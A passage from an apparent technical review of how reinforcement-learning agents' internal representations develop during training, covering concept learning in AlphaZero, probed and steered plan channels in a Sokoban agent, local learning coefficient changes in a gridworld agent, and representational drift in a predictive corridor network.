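where zₜ⁺ is the activity t moves into the chosen line and zₜ⁻ is the activity at the same point in a weaker line. Such a direction is a candidate for the idea behind the plan. When they tried a related method on known strategic themes, strengthening the activity along a theme's direction helped the network solve more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the network uses such directions, which McGrath and colleagues' probes could not provide.

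Schut and colleagues then tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. They chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant moves, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. Students taught this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because the network's activity on human games could account for them at least as well as its activity on AlphaZero's games.

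Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%, which works out to a combined rise from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. There were few puzzles and no second group practising on unrelated ones, so some of the improvement could come from the later puzzles being easier or from the grandmasters getting used to AlphaZero's style.

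### What could determine the order

The experiment with earlier checkpoints suggests that the network learned some concepts late because it lacked suitable examples, even though it already had the simpler concepts needed to build them. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student could reach a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 100,000 epochs of self-play. This may not apply to concepts in general, since Schut and colleagues deliberately kept those that were easy to teach.

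Hex provides further evidence that AlphaZero doesn't learn concepts strictly from simple to complex. Every pattern in the game seems to depend on knowing which cells are neighbours. Lovering and colleagues looked for this knowledge in the weights of the network's first layer and found that it began to develop only about halfway through training, after results on the behavioural tests had started to improve. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the network matched nearly all the neighbours correctly. The researchers conclude that concepts of different complexity develop in parallel.

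The games can affect the order in which concepts are learned, even if the network could represent every concept from the start. When both players move almost at random, a weak king position matters little because neither can organise an attack, and extra pieces are more likely to decide the game. Once both sides protect their pieces and can carry out an attack, king safety starts to predict the result, so representing it becomes useful to the network. This would explain why several concepts gained weight together around 32,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues note that the timing of the sudden change in openings would also depend on how often the self-play games switched to new networks.

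How often a position occurs also affects how well AlphaZero learns it. Neumann and Gros measured the errors in AlphaZero's value predictions for individual Connect Four positions. The errors were smallest for the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and take a conventional solver longest to work out. This result may not extend to concepts, because a concept such as king safety applies to many positions that are each rare.

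Neumann and Gros's findings for the African board game Oware show that how often positions occur can also contribute to forgetting. Oware games often end in one of a few nearly empty boards, so some late positions are very common. The largest agent's predictions for late positions improved throughout training, but its predictions for early positions improved at first and then got worse, even as its average error continued to fall. Neumann and Gros suggest that changing game results disrupted what the network had learned about openings, while the nearly fixed results of late positions protected what it had learned about endings.

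In Go, programs like AlphaZero can be slow to learn ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board by repeatedly threatening to capture them. People learn ladders quickly, although following one may mean looking 30 or more moves ahead. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) reproduced AlphaZero's training and found that their program learned ladders slowly and never mastered them. Its play on 100 ladder tests also got worse after each cut in the learning rate before recovering. Facebook AI (2019) suggests that such programs learn ladders by brute force instead of generalising from individual examples. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) also found, by training a new output on frozen networks, that programs of this kind struggle to recognise ladders fully.

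Tian and colleagues found no such delay, as their program learned good middle-game and endgame moves at nearly the same rate. In the place-field model, value had to spread back from the reward one position at a time. AlphaZero trains every position directly on the final result, so it doesn't have to learn the endgame first.

Finally, some of the order may come from the probes. The difference between the two sides' piece counts requires only a subtraction, and the input always contained the information, but McGrath and colleagues' sparse probes could predict it only after training had gathered that information into a form they could use. Sparse probes can also miss information that is spread across many units. If different units signal a threat to the queen on different squares, a probe limited to a few units may cover only the squares where the threat is most common.

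Recent work doesn't settle which explanation matters most. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows chess concepts from layer to layer in a finished network, so it can't show when they appeared during training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares checkpoints of language models trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. In one model, probes for the strategic situation scored 0.686 before this training and 0.684 after it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a visible sequence of new concepts. However, these models had already learned from large amounts of text, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights.

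Training a new network on a fixed collection of games from a late AlphaZero checkpoint would help separate the explanations. All the games would be strong, so king safety would predict results from the first training step. If material still came first, the cause would more likely be how often each concept appears, how the concepts depend on each other or how easily each can be read out of the network than the changing quality of play. Researchers could then vary how often each concept appears in the collection and see whether its place in the order changes.

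## Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied has no hand-written search procedure like AlphaZero's and no built-in model of how moves change the board, so any looking ahead has to happen in its network's activity. They found a code for future moves in that activity and tracked it through early training. They also altered the code to see whether the agent's moves would change. No one has yet run this test on the maze agent's route code.

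### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single move can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 10 for solving the level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

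The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer mainly combines the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights across the whole board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million transitions (single steps in the game), after which it solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

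Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for the first few steps. The board doesn't change during the wait, so the agent gains only computation. Five waiting steps give this network 15 extra passes. The extra computation would help an agent that plans, but it might also help one with a complicated set of learned habits. To tell the two apart, Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network.

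### Reading a plan square by square

They probed for two features of each square. The approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. The push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each feature can be up, down, left, right or never.

Suppose the agent is about to push a box two squares right and then one square up, onto a target. The push-direction labels trace this route, with "right" on the box's current square and the next one, and "up" on the third. Every other square is labeled "never" if the agent will push no other boxes.

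The probe sees only one square's 32 activities in one layer, written as a list g. For each possible label k, it computes a score

lₖ = wₖ · g,

where wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights, and it predicts the label with the highest score. Five labels with 32 weights each make 160 parameters. The same probe serves every square.

Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, a probe could be highly accurate without detecting any plan. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each label, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 is the average over the five labels. Probes on the trained agent scored 0.80 to 0.86 for approach direction and 0.87 to 0.93 for push direction, depending on the layer. Probes trained on the raw contents of the square scored 0.23 and 0.25.

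That baseline is weak because there is little information in one square about the rest of the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares raised the baseline to 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the network's scores. Adding the neighbours improved the network's probes much less, so most of the information about a square's future is stored at that square.

The network does not seem to store its plan as an ordered list of moves. Despite their 10,240 parameters, probes that used a layer's activity for the whole board predicted the agent's action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

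When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted push directions as arrows, routes seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met. Some routes changed after running into an obstacle or leading two boxes to the same target. These are selected examples, but a set of purpose-built levels provides a more systematic test. In each, the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. To solve at least half the levels at a given corridor length, the agent needed no waiting steps for length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14. One would expect this if a plan has to spread back from the end of the corridor before the agent can detect that the first push is a mistake.

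### When the plans appear

To find out when these codes develop, Bush and colleagues trained new probes on checkpoints taken every million transitions for the first 50 million. They also ran each checkpoint on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels, which are harder than most of the training levels, and counted how many it could solve only if it first waited five steps.

Both measures rose over the same part of training. Bush and colleagues plotted one against the other, described the correlation as strong, and found the same pattern in all three layers. Checkpoints with good plan codes gained more from waiting than those with poor codes, which gained little.

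However, many things improve early in training, and any two of them will be correlated across checkpoints. An agent that can barely play may gain nothing from waiting because medium levels are much too hard for it. The probe scores could also rise because the agent's play becomes more predictable. The count of extra levels leaves out levels that the agent could solve without waiting but failed after waiting, so it may overstate the benefit.

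In a second comparison, Bush and colleagues examined planning more directly by measuring how much the probes' predictions improved between the first and last of the 15 extra passes at each checkpoint. This ability to refine a plan also appeared early in training, and the checkpoints that had it were the ones that solved more levels after waiting. More predictable behaviour is a less likely explanation here, because the predictions before and after the wait concern the same episodes. Some of the improvement could still come from the hidden state settling into the kind of activity the probes were trained on.

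### Changing the plan

The interventions used the probes' own weights. To make the network represent a square as having label k, Bush and colleagues added the corresponding weights to the activity there:

g′ = g + wₖ.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. To intervene, they added "never" to the squares along the short route and a direction to the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size. The table shows the success rates next to the probe scores.

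| Layer | Approach direction, macro F1 | Agent takes the long path (random control) | Push direction, macro F1 | Box takes the long route (random control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 0.87 | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 0.86 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 0.93 | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 0.85 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 0.87 | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The probes' weights did better than random weights in all six comparisons, but results for the random weights varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for agent paths, so some of them must have worked fairly often. With only two options, disrupting the short one may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The clearest result is for box routes in layer 3, where the random weights almost never worked. The table also shows that the layer where a feature is easiest to read isn't always the best place to change it. Push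 direction is most readable in layer 2, but changing it works best in layer 3.

Bush and colleagues also used interventions to improve the agent's play. They tested it on 200 levels where the obvious first push would block a corridor. The agent solved none of them when it moved immediately, but most when it had extra time before moving. Adding one or two directions to its plan let it solve levels of this kind without the extra time.

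These results are good evidence that the finished agent uses the codes to choose its moves. Bush and colleagues intervened only after training, so the results can't show when the agent began using them. Repeating the interventions at every checkpoint, with probes trained on that checkpoint, would show when the codes began to affect behaviour.

The agent's path codes also have less influence in ordinary levels than the table suggests. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC network of the same design and intervened on it in difficult levels from a standard collection. Changing the represented push direction produced the intended action 49% of the time, or 83% if any of the three alternative directions counted. For the agent's own direction, the figures were 7% and 21%. In a hard level, the agent's path depends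 largely on which box it has to push next, whereas in Bush and colleagues' path levels the choice of path did not depend on the boxes.

A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), located the plan more precisely. In each layer, the 32 numbers kept for a square belong to 32 channels that each cover the whole board. The study found that single channels often represent future moves in one direction. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Of the 96 channels, the study identified 59 that carry parts of the plan. Erasing what these 59 had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut it by 41.3%.

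Changing these channels directly also succeeded more often than using probe weights, with success rates of 53% rather than 21% for agent movements and 86% rather than 83% for box movements. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. A probe's score may therefore rise during training because such channels have become more informative, even if the channels that control behaviour have not changed.

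### Training beyond 50 million transitions

At 50 million transitions, a fifth of the way through training, the probes scored somewhat lower than they did on the finished agent. Bush and colleagues infer that the codes improved slightly over the rest of the run. The checkpoint probes were trained on only a third as many episodes, but that probably explains little of the gap, since even 1,000 episodes provide a great many examples for fitting 160 parameters. The agent's behaviour becoming more predictable could explain more of it.

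The only later measurement was taken at the end of training, so we can't tell whether the codes stopped improving at 60 million transitions or were still improving at 240 million. The network could still change after the early checkpoints. Its learning rate fell steadily to zero, and if it fell linearly over the whole run, 64% of the learning rate summed over all updates came after 50 million transitions. The early checkpoints also don't show whether any later change happened while the return was flat.

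Taufeeque and colleagues' network offers a longer view, as it trained for 2 billion steps. Its timing may not apply directly to Bush and colleagues' agent, because it received images instead of symbols and paid a penalty ten times as large for each step. Its performance on new levels was as follows:

| Training steps | Return, ordinary levels | Solved, ordinary levels | Solved, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|
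| 100 million | 9.58 | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 10.21 | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 10.47 | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 10.52 | 99.3% | 76.6% |

During the second billion steps, the agent's return on ordinary levels, the kind used in training, rose by only 0.05, while the share of medium levels it solved rose by more than six percentage points. The agent was still getting better at planning, but most ordinary levels were too easy for this to raise its return much. It could keep improving because the training set also contains occasional hard levels.

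Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from waiting, meaning the extra levels the agent solves when made to wait first, appeared within 70 million training steps. The benefit grew a little more until 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. A shrinking benefit needn't mean worse planning, because an agent that solves more levels straight away has fewer left to gain by waiting. The trained agent also gives itself time by walking in circles before it touches a box. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of this early circling. The benefit from waiting is therefore a reasonable sign that planning has begun, but a poor measure of how it develops later.

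The most direct evidence of late change comes from the weights. When two directions compete on the same square, the finished network strengthens the leading one and suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves (s) and to those of other directions (c), and combined them as

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|).

This score was about −1 for the first 10 million steps, then rose to +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. It stayed there, while s kept growing to about 0.5 and c to about −0.2 by the end of training.

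The formula makes the change look more abrupt than it was. The score is +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, whatever their size, so s = 0.01 and c = −0.01 give the same score as the final weights. The jump therefore marks the point at which both weights had the right sign. The weights kept growing in size after that while the score stayed flat, just as the maze agent's location maps kept changing during a flat score.

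Larger weights may improve planning, up to a point. The finished network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, and on large boards its plans faded as they got longer. Multiplying the weights that update its hidden state by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25, but stronger scaling could make it stick to a bad plan. The scaling also changed many weights besides those that settle competition between directions, so it doesn't show what the growth of those particular weights contributed during training.

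Four other networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar plan channels, and most showed the same pattern of competition. But the data on how the weights grew during training come only from the main network. They cover 19 million to 2 billion steps as a whole, so they don't show how much of the growth came after the first billion steps, when the return on ordinary levels was nearly flat. Probing and altering the plan channels at 1 billion and again at 2 billion steps would show whether the plans themselves were still changing.

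## A gridworld agent whose solution becomes simpler after its policy is optimal

In the Sokoban network, the weights that settle competition between plans kept growing for a long time, but the agent was still getting better at hard levels, which could explain the growth. That explanation is less plausible for the gridworld agent that Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. The grid was small enough to calculate the agent's expected return exactly at any checkpoint. After the agent had learned to take the shortest path to its goal, its return barely changed, but a measure of its solution's complexity kept falling.

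### The mouse, the cheese and the training rule

The grid has 11 by 11 open cells with a wall around the edge. The agent, a mouse, can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it runs into the wall. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, which earns a reward of 1. If this takes T steps, the return is γᵀ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor. If time runs out first, the return is 0.

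The mixing parameter α controls where the cheese appears. With probability 1 − α it is in the top-left corner, and with probability α it is equally likely to be in any cell. The mouse starts in a random cell other than the cheese's. An agent can perform perfectly at α = 0 by always heading for the corner, but at α = 1 the corner is no more likely than any other cell to hold the cheese. Most of the results come from agents trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. At this α, the cheese is in the corner in about 40% of episodes.

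The network sees the whole grid, so it needs no memory and has none. It has 15 convolutional layers, which compute features of each part of the grid from the cells around it, followed by a few fully connected layers that output the four action probabilities. There are only 121 × 120 = 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese. This is why Elliott and colleagues could calculate the expected return R(w) for any setting w of the weights, and from it the regret,

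G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R_max is the best achievable expected return. A regret of zero means that the policy can't be improved.

They trained the network with plain REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. After each batch of 9,600 episodes, it makes every action the agent took more probable, in proportion to the discounted reward that followed. Unlike the shortcut maze agent, which compared each outcome with its critic's prediction, this agent has no critic or other baseline. Since the reward is never negative, even a wasted step becomes more probable if the mouse eventually reaches the cheese. Good steps become more probable than wasted ones only because larger returns follow them. The learning rate was constant, so a falling learning rate can't explain any levelling off here, though it might in AlphaZero.

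### Three policies on the way to the cheese

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the agent typically goes through three stages, with long stretches of nearly constant regret and fast transitions between them.

- **The blind policy.** The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- **The corner policy.** The mouse takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, and goes through the cheese if it lies on such a path.
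- **The cheese policy.** The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese.

The blind policy reaches the corner but wastes steps pushing against the wall. If the cheese is in the corner and the mouse starts on the top row ten cells to the right, half its moves are upward into the wall, so it needs 20 steps on average instead of ten. With γ = 0.98, its expected return from there is 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the corner policy. This difference of 0.15 would be 0.19 at γ = 0.97 and 0.09 at γ = 0.99, so a lower γ gives the agent a stronger incentive to abandon the blind policy.

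The corner policy is perfect whenever the cheese is in the corner, or the mouse starts to the right of the cheese, below it, or both. These conditions hold in 29% of random placements. In the other 71%, the mouse walks away from the cheese or past it and never reaches it. At α = 0.6, these failures make up 42.5% of training episodes. A higher α would make them more common and so increase the incentive to learn the cheese policy.

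Elliott and colleagues assigned a checkpoint to a stage if its action probabilities differed from those of the corresponding policy by less than 15% of the largest possible distance. By this criterion, 23 of 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 went through all three stages. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same task, found that 25 of 104 agents trained with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 skipped a stage, going straight from the blind policy to the cheese policy. Agents trained with α = 1 had no incentive to favour the corner and also went directly to an optimal policy.

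### Complexity as a volume of weights

Regret measures how good a solution is, while the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how precisely the weights have to be set to get that solution. Near a given solution, the weight settings whose regret is at most ε higher fill a volume that shrinks as ε does. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines λ by how fast that volume shrinks. For small ε, multiplying ε by a factor of a multiplies the volume by about a^λ.

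*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) illustrates this with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with an area of πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the loss is instead (w₁w₂ − 1)², it depends only on the product of the weights, like the output of the two-weight toy network with the junction. Doubling one weight and halving the other therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The settings with a loss below ε now form a band along a curve, and the width of the band is proportional to √ε. Halving ε shrinks the band's area by a factor of only 1.41, so λ = ½.

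If every small change to a solution's d weights, alone or in combination, increases regret quadratically, the LLC (λ) is d/2. The mouse's network has about 197,000 weights, so its LLC would be nearly 99,000. Elliott and colleagues' estimates are in the tens and hundreds, so nearly all small changes to the weights must have almost no effect on regret.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network of this size. Elliott and colleagues instead started from a checkpoint and let the weights wander. At each step, the weights moved a little towards lower regret, a little back towards the checkpoint and a little at random. The estimate is

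λ̂ = nβ × (average regret while wandering − regret at the checkpoint),

where nβ, set to 1,000, controls how strongly the weights are drawn to low regret. An estimate of 100 therefore means that the disturbance raised regret by 0.1 on average.

### When a more complex policy wins

The theory behind the LLC concerns an idealised Bayesian learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings of the weights rather than choosing one. After n episodes, its belief in a setting w is proportional to e^(−nG(w)), ignoring its fixed starting belief and the error in estimating G from a limited number of episodes.

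Consider a region around a locally best solution with regret G₀. Most of the belief there falls on settings whose regret is within about 1/n of G₀, because the exponential strongly penalises anything worse. By the definition of the LLC, the volume of those settings is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The region's total share of belief is therefore roughly e^(−nG₀) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

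F = nG₀ + λ log n.

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. In the free energy, regret is multiplied by n and complexity only by log n, so the learner can favour a simple but poor policy while n is small, then favours a better, more complex one as n grows.

The switch comes when the two free energies are equal. For a simple policy with regret G₁ and LLC λ₁, and a better one with G₂ and λ₂, this means

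nG₁ + λ₁ log n = nG₂ + λ₂ log n.

Moving the regrets to one side and the LLCs to the other, and writing δG = G₁ − G₂ and δλ = λ₂ − λ₁, gives the switching point n*:

n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

Between the blind policy and the corner policy, δλ is 97.75. With an illustrative regret gap of 0.1, the right-hand side is 977.5 and n* is about 8,890. At 5,000 episodes, the corner policy lowers the regret term by 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 but adds 97.75 × log 5,000 ≈ 833 in complexity, so the blind policy still has the lower free energy. At 20,000 episodes, the corner policy has the lower free energy because it lowers the regret term by 2,000 and adds only about 968 in complexity. The switch from the blind policy to the corner policy is abrupt because belief depends exponentially on free energy.

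From this, Elliott and colleagues predicted that a network trained by gradient descent would also improve in sudden drops in regret, with a rise in the LLC at each drop. Both predictions came true in the grid. But they are qualitative, and the formula does badly if we take its numbers literally. A single training update already uses 9,600 episodes, more than the 8,890 in the example, so the agent should leave the blind policy almost immediately. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of updates the first transition took as

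−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

which matched their runs to within about 9%. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 it gives 988 updates, or 9.5 million episodes.

The formula also doesn't easily account for the order of the stages. The corner policy misses the cheese in 42.5% of training episodes, in which the shortest path would earn about 0.88, so the regret gap between it and the cheese policy is about 0.37. With the mean LLC estimates for these two policies, the cheese policy should overtake the corner policy at about 4,600 episodes. Unless the regret gap between the corner and blind policies is larger than 0.18, this happens before the corner policy overtakes the blind one, so a Bayesian learner would skip the corner policy. Elliott and colleagues' data suggest the same. In the 23 runs with all three stages, the LLC rose more per unit of regret removed in the first transition than in the second,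 but a Bayesian learner would prefer the corner policy at some point only if the LLC rose less in the first. They made this comparison for another purpose, to show that the LLC isn't just a linear function of regret.

A likely reason for the mismatch is that gradient descent moves in small steps from its current solution, so it can't compare distant solutions and jump to the better one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a different theory of learning in stages, developed for simplified networks. In this theory, training slows down near a series of saddle points, where the loss is nearly level but can still fall in some directions. This would also produce plateaus and sudden drops, with a more complex solution each time, and it doesn't require a Bayesian learner.

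Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how the Bayesian learner's belief relates to gradient descent. Their theorem also requires that no episode can return more than the best policy's average from the same start. The grid meets this condition because every move has a fixed effect. A game of chance usually doesn't, because a worse policy sometimes gets lucky and beats that average. For policies that are only locally best, as the blind and corner policies are supposed to be, the formula needs a further condition that has to be checked in each case.

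### A staircase and then a slow decline

The LLC estimates are measurements of the trained networks, even if the theory is only an analogy. The table shows the mean LLC estimates across 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, and the average rise in regret each mean corresponds to when nβ is 1,000.

| Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Average rise in regret under disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 28.4 | 0.03 |
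| Corner | 126.2 | 0.13 |
| Cheese | 328.7 | 0.33 |

The estimates jumped at the transitions, just as regret dropped. The rise of 0.33 in regret, from almost zero, is nearly as large as the gap between the cheese policy and the corner policy. The sampler therefore explores weights whose policies perform much worse than the checkpoint's, while the LLC is defined for tolerances close to zero. The estimates are better understood as a measure of how easily random changes to the weights damage the policy than as exact values of λ.

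LLC estimates pick up differences between policies that don't always show up in the regret. If the cheese is always in the corner, a policy that goes to the corner and one that goes to the cheese have the same regret. When Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC using only such episodes, the transition between the two policies was still often visible as a spike or a change of slope, although these estimates varied much more from run to run.

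In the follow-up, Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC of each part of the network separately, keeping the other weights fixed. During the blind stage, nearly all of the complexity was in the last two layers. This makes sense because a policy that ignores the grid doesn't depend on the layers that process it. At the transition to the corner policy, the LLC of the convolutional layers rose sharply, suggesting that the agent had begun to use the grid, and these layers had most of the complexity from then on.

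Once the agent had the cheese policy, the LLC stopped rising and gradually declined in every run, while the policy and the regret barely changed. In ten runs that the follow-up examined closely, the rank correlation between the LLC estimate and training time within this stage averaged −0.99, so the decline was almost uninterrupted. The norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) rose steadily throughout training, even as the LLC fell, and stayed between 70 and 77.

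### What may be getting simpler

Elliott and colleagues interpret the decline in the LLC as gradient descent simplifying the way the network represents a fixed policy. Their evidence comes from the weights and the regret at nearby weight settings. A lower LLC means more of those nearby settings do almost as well. We can't infer from this whether fewer units are active, or whether their responses have become more regular or changed at all.

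The follow-up gives a more specific account using susceptibility, which measures how much the LLC of one part of the network would change if training included slightly more episodes with a particular starting arrangement of mouse and cheese. When the cheese policy first appeared, the susceptibilities formed two clusters, one for arrangements the corner policy could already handle, with the mouse to the right of the cheese or below it, and one for the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network keeps a simple routine for the arrangements it had already mastered, adds a more complex one for the others, and then gradually removes the distinction. In line with this, the clusters moved closer together during the final stage, with an average rank correlation of −0.96 between their distance and training time.

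Agents trained with α = 1 complicate this account because they never learn the corner policy and so have no old routine to keep. Early in their optimal stage, 80 of 101 still had one or two directions that formed a separate cluster, such as all arrangements with the mouse directly to the left of the cheese. The random starting weights mostly determined which directions these were. By the end of training, only 2 of 97 agents had separate directions by the same criterion. The network evidently tends to treat some directions differently at first even when earlier training hasn't favoured them, and this difference in the susceptibilities also fades.

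A test on the units' activity gave a different result. For each arrangement with the mouse and cheese in line, Elliott and colleagues recorded a layer's activity, then moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse and recorded it again. They added increasing multiples of the difference between the two recordings to the original activity until the network no longer ranked the step towards the cheese highest. The multiple needed measures how hard it is to steer the network away from the cheese.

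If the corner policy leaves a specialised routine behind, agents that went through that policy should resist more when the mouse is to the right of the cheese or below it than when the mouse is to the left or above. This difference should be smaller in agents that skipped the corner policy, and it should shrink as the routines merge. The table shows the average difference for the 104 agents trained with α = 0.5.

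| | First checkpoint with the cheese policy | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the corner policy (79 agents) | 0.111 | 0.176 |
| Skipped it (25 agents) | 0.193 | 0.297 |

Both expectations were wrong. The difference was larger in agents that had skipped the corner policy, and it grew in both groups. Elliott and colleagues can't explain this. They suggest that the asymmetry may have several components and that steering detects one that doesn't decline, but their methods can't test this. The growth is at least as interesting for the question of late change as the fall in the LLC, because it concerns how the network responds to changes in its units' activity. However, some of the growth may have occurred while the policy was still improving, since a checkpoint can count as having the cheese policy before its action probabilities have settled.

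Part of the fall in the LLC may come simply from the agent growing more certain of its actions, which would require no change in how the network finds the cheese. An agent that outputs probabilities can always become a little more certain. Suppose it has only two actions, and the logit for the right one exceeds the logit for the wrong one by 4, so that it makes a mistake 1.8% of the time. If a random change to the weights reduces this margin by 3, the mistake rate rises to 27%. With a margin of 8, the same reduction raises it from 0.03% to 0.7%. Both agents play almost perfectly before the change, but the second would get a much lower LLC estimate. REINFORCE keeps increasing the margin, because every successful episode makes the actions in it more probable. The growing norm of the weights fits this explanation.

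Greater certainty probably can't explain all of the changes. If it shrank all the susceptibilities by the same factor, the distance between the clusters relative to their spread would not change. That relative distance also fell, though much less consistently, with an average rank correlation of −0.52 with training time. Elliott and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between three possibilities: the routines becoming equally complex, a reorganisation that leaves complexity unchanged, and a proportional decline in everything they measured. One could test the role of certainty by taking a checkpoint from early in the final stage, scaling up its output weights to match the certainty of a late checkpoint, and estimating the LLC again.

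This agent would also be ideal for measuring how the units' activity changes. It has no hidden state, and researchers could feed all 14,520 arrangements to every checkpoint, so the agent's path and memory could not affect the comparison as they constantly did with the shortcut maze agent. If the activity patterns changed during the final stage by more than a uniform scaling, the network would be reorganising its representation, not only becoming more certain.

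It isn't clear what the decline in the LLC means, but it can't come from improving value predictions, because the network makes none. This differs from the place-field model, where those predictions alone were enough to move the fields while behaviour stayed constant. Training in the gridworld adjusts only the policy, yet the solution keeps changing after the policy has almost stopped changing.

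## Slow change in a predictive network that has already learned its task

The network in this section learns to predict its next visual input as it moves along a corridor. It receives no reward and chooses no actions, but it isolates one possible cause of late change, noise in the learning process. Other causes were possible for the gridworld agent, which could still become more certain of its actions after its policy was optimal, and for the shortcut maze agent, which still had a little return to gain. The corridor network's units kept changing long after its prediction error had levelled off, and with plain gradient descent they did so only if the experimenters added noise.

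### The corridor network

Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, simulated an agent that moves along a corridor at constant speed, varies its heading slightly at random and turns round near the ends. Smooth random patterns cover the walls. At each step the network receives the agent's velocity and its current view, and outputs a prediction of the next view. It has one hidden layer:

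ŷₜ = σ(xₜmᵀ + b)nᵀ.

Here xₜ is the input, m and n are the weights into and out of the hidden layer, and b is a set of constants, one per unit. The function σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so a unit is silent whenever its total input is negative. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and real views.

Ratzon and colleagues trained the network by gradient descent and added a small random change, which they call update noise, to every weight at every step. The loss dropped quickly and then stayed roughly constant. They kept training for far longer than the initial learning had taken, and the share of active units, those that respond to at least one input, slowly fell. The units' average spatial information rose, and their spatial maps kept changing, though more and more slowly.

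They calculated spatial information with the same formula as Lin and colleagues but divided the result by the unit's average activity, so doubling a unit's activity everywhere does not change its score. If the corridor is divided into 100 equally visited sections, a unit that is equally active in half of them and silent in the rest scores 1 bit, and a unit that is active in only one scores 6.6 bits.

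The average can still rise without any active unit becoming more selective, because silent units have no defined score and are left out. If two units score 1 bit and two score 3 bits, the average is 2 bits, and it rises to 3 when the two lower-scoring units go silent. This is probably not the whole explanation here, since the maps of individual units also became more sharply tuned.

The agent moves by fixed rules that the network can't influence, so a change in behaviour can't explain the changing maps here, though it might in the shortcut maze.

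### Three overlapping phases

*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a lasting change in the representations of a task while performance, sensory input and motor output stay the same. It excludes fluctuations that return to an average. Ratzon and colleagues divide drift of this kind into a directed and an undirected phase, which follow the phase of learning:

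| Phase | Duration | Performance | Activity statistics | Tuning of individual units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Short | Changes | Change | Changes |
| Directed drift | Long | Constant | Change | Changes |
| Undirected drift | Endless | Constant | Constant | Changes |

The activity statistics, such as the share of active units or their average spatial information, describe the whole layer. During undirected drift, 30 of 100 units might be active at every checkpoint, but not always the same 30, and their maps would move.

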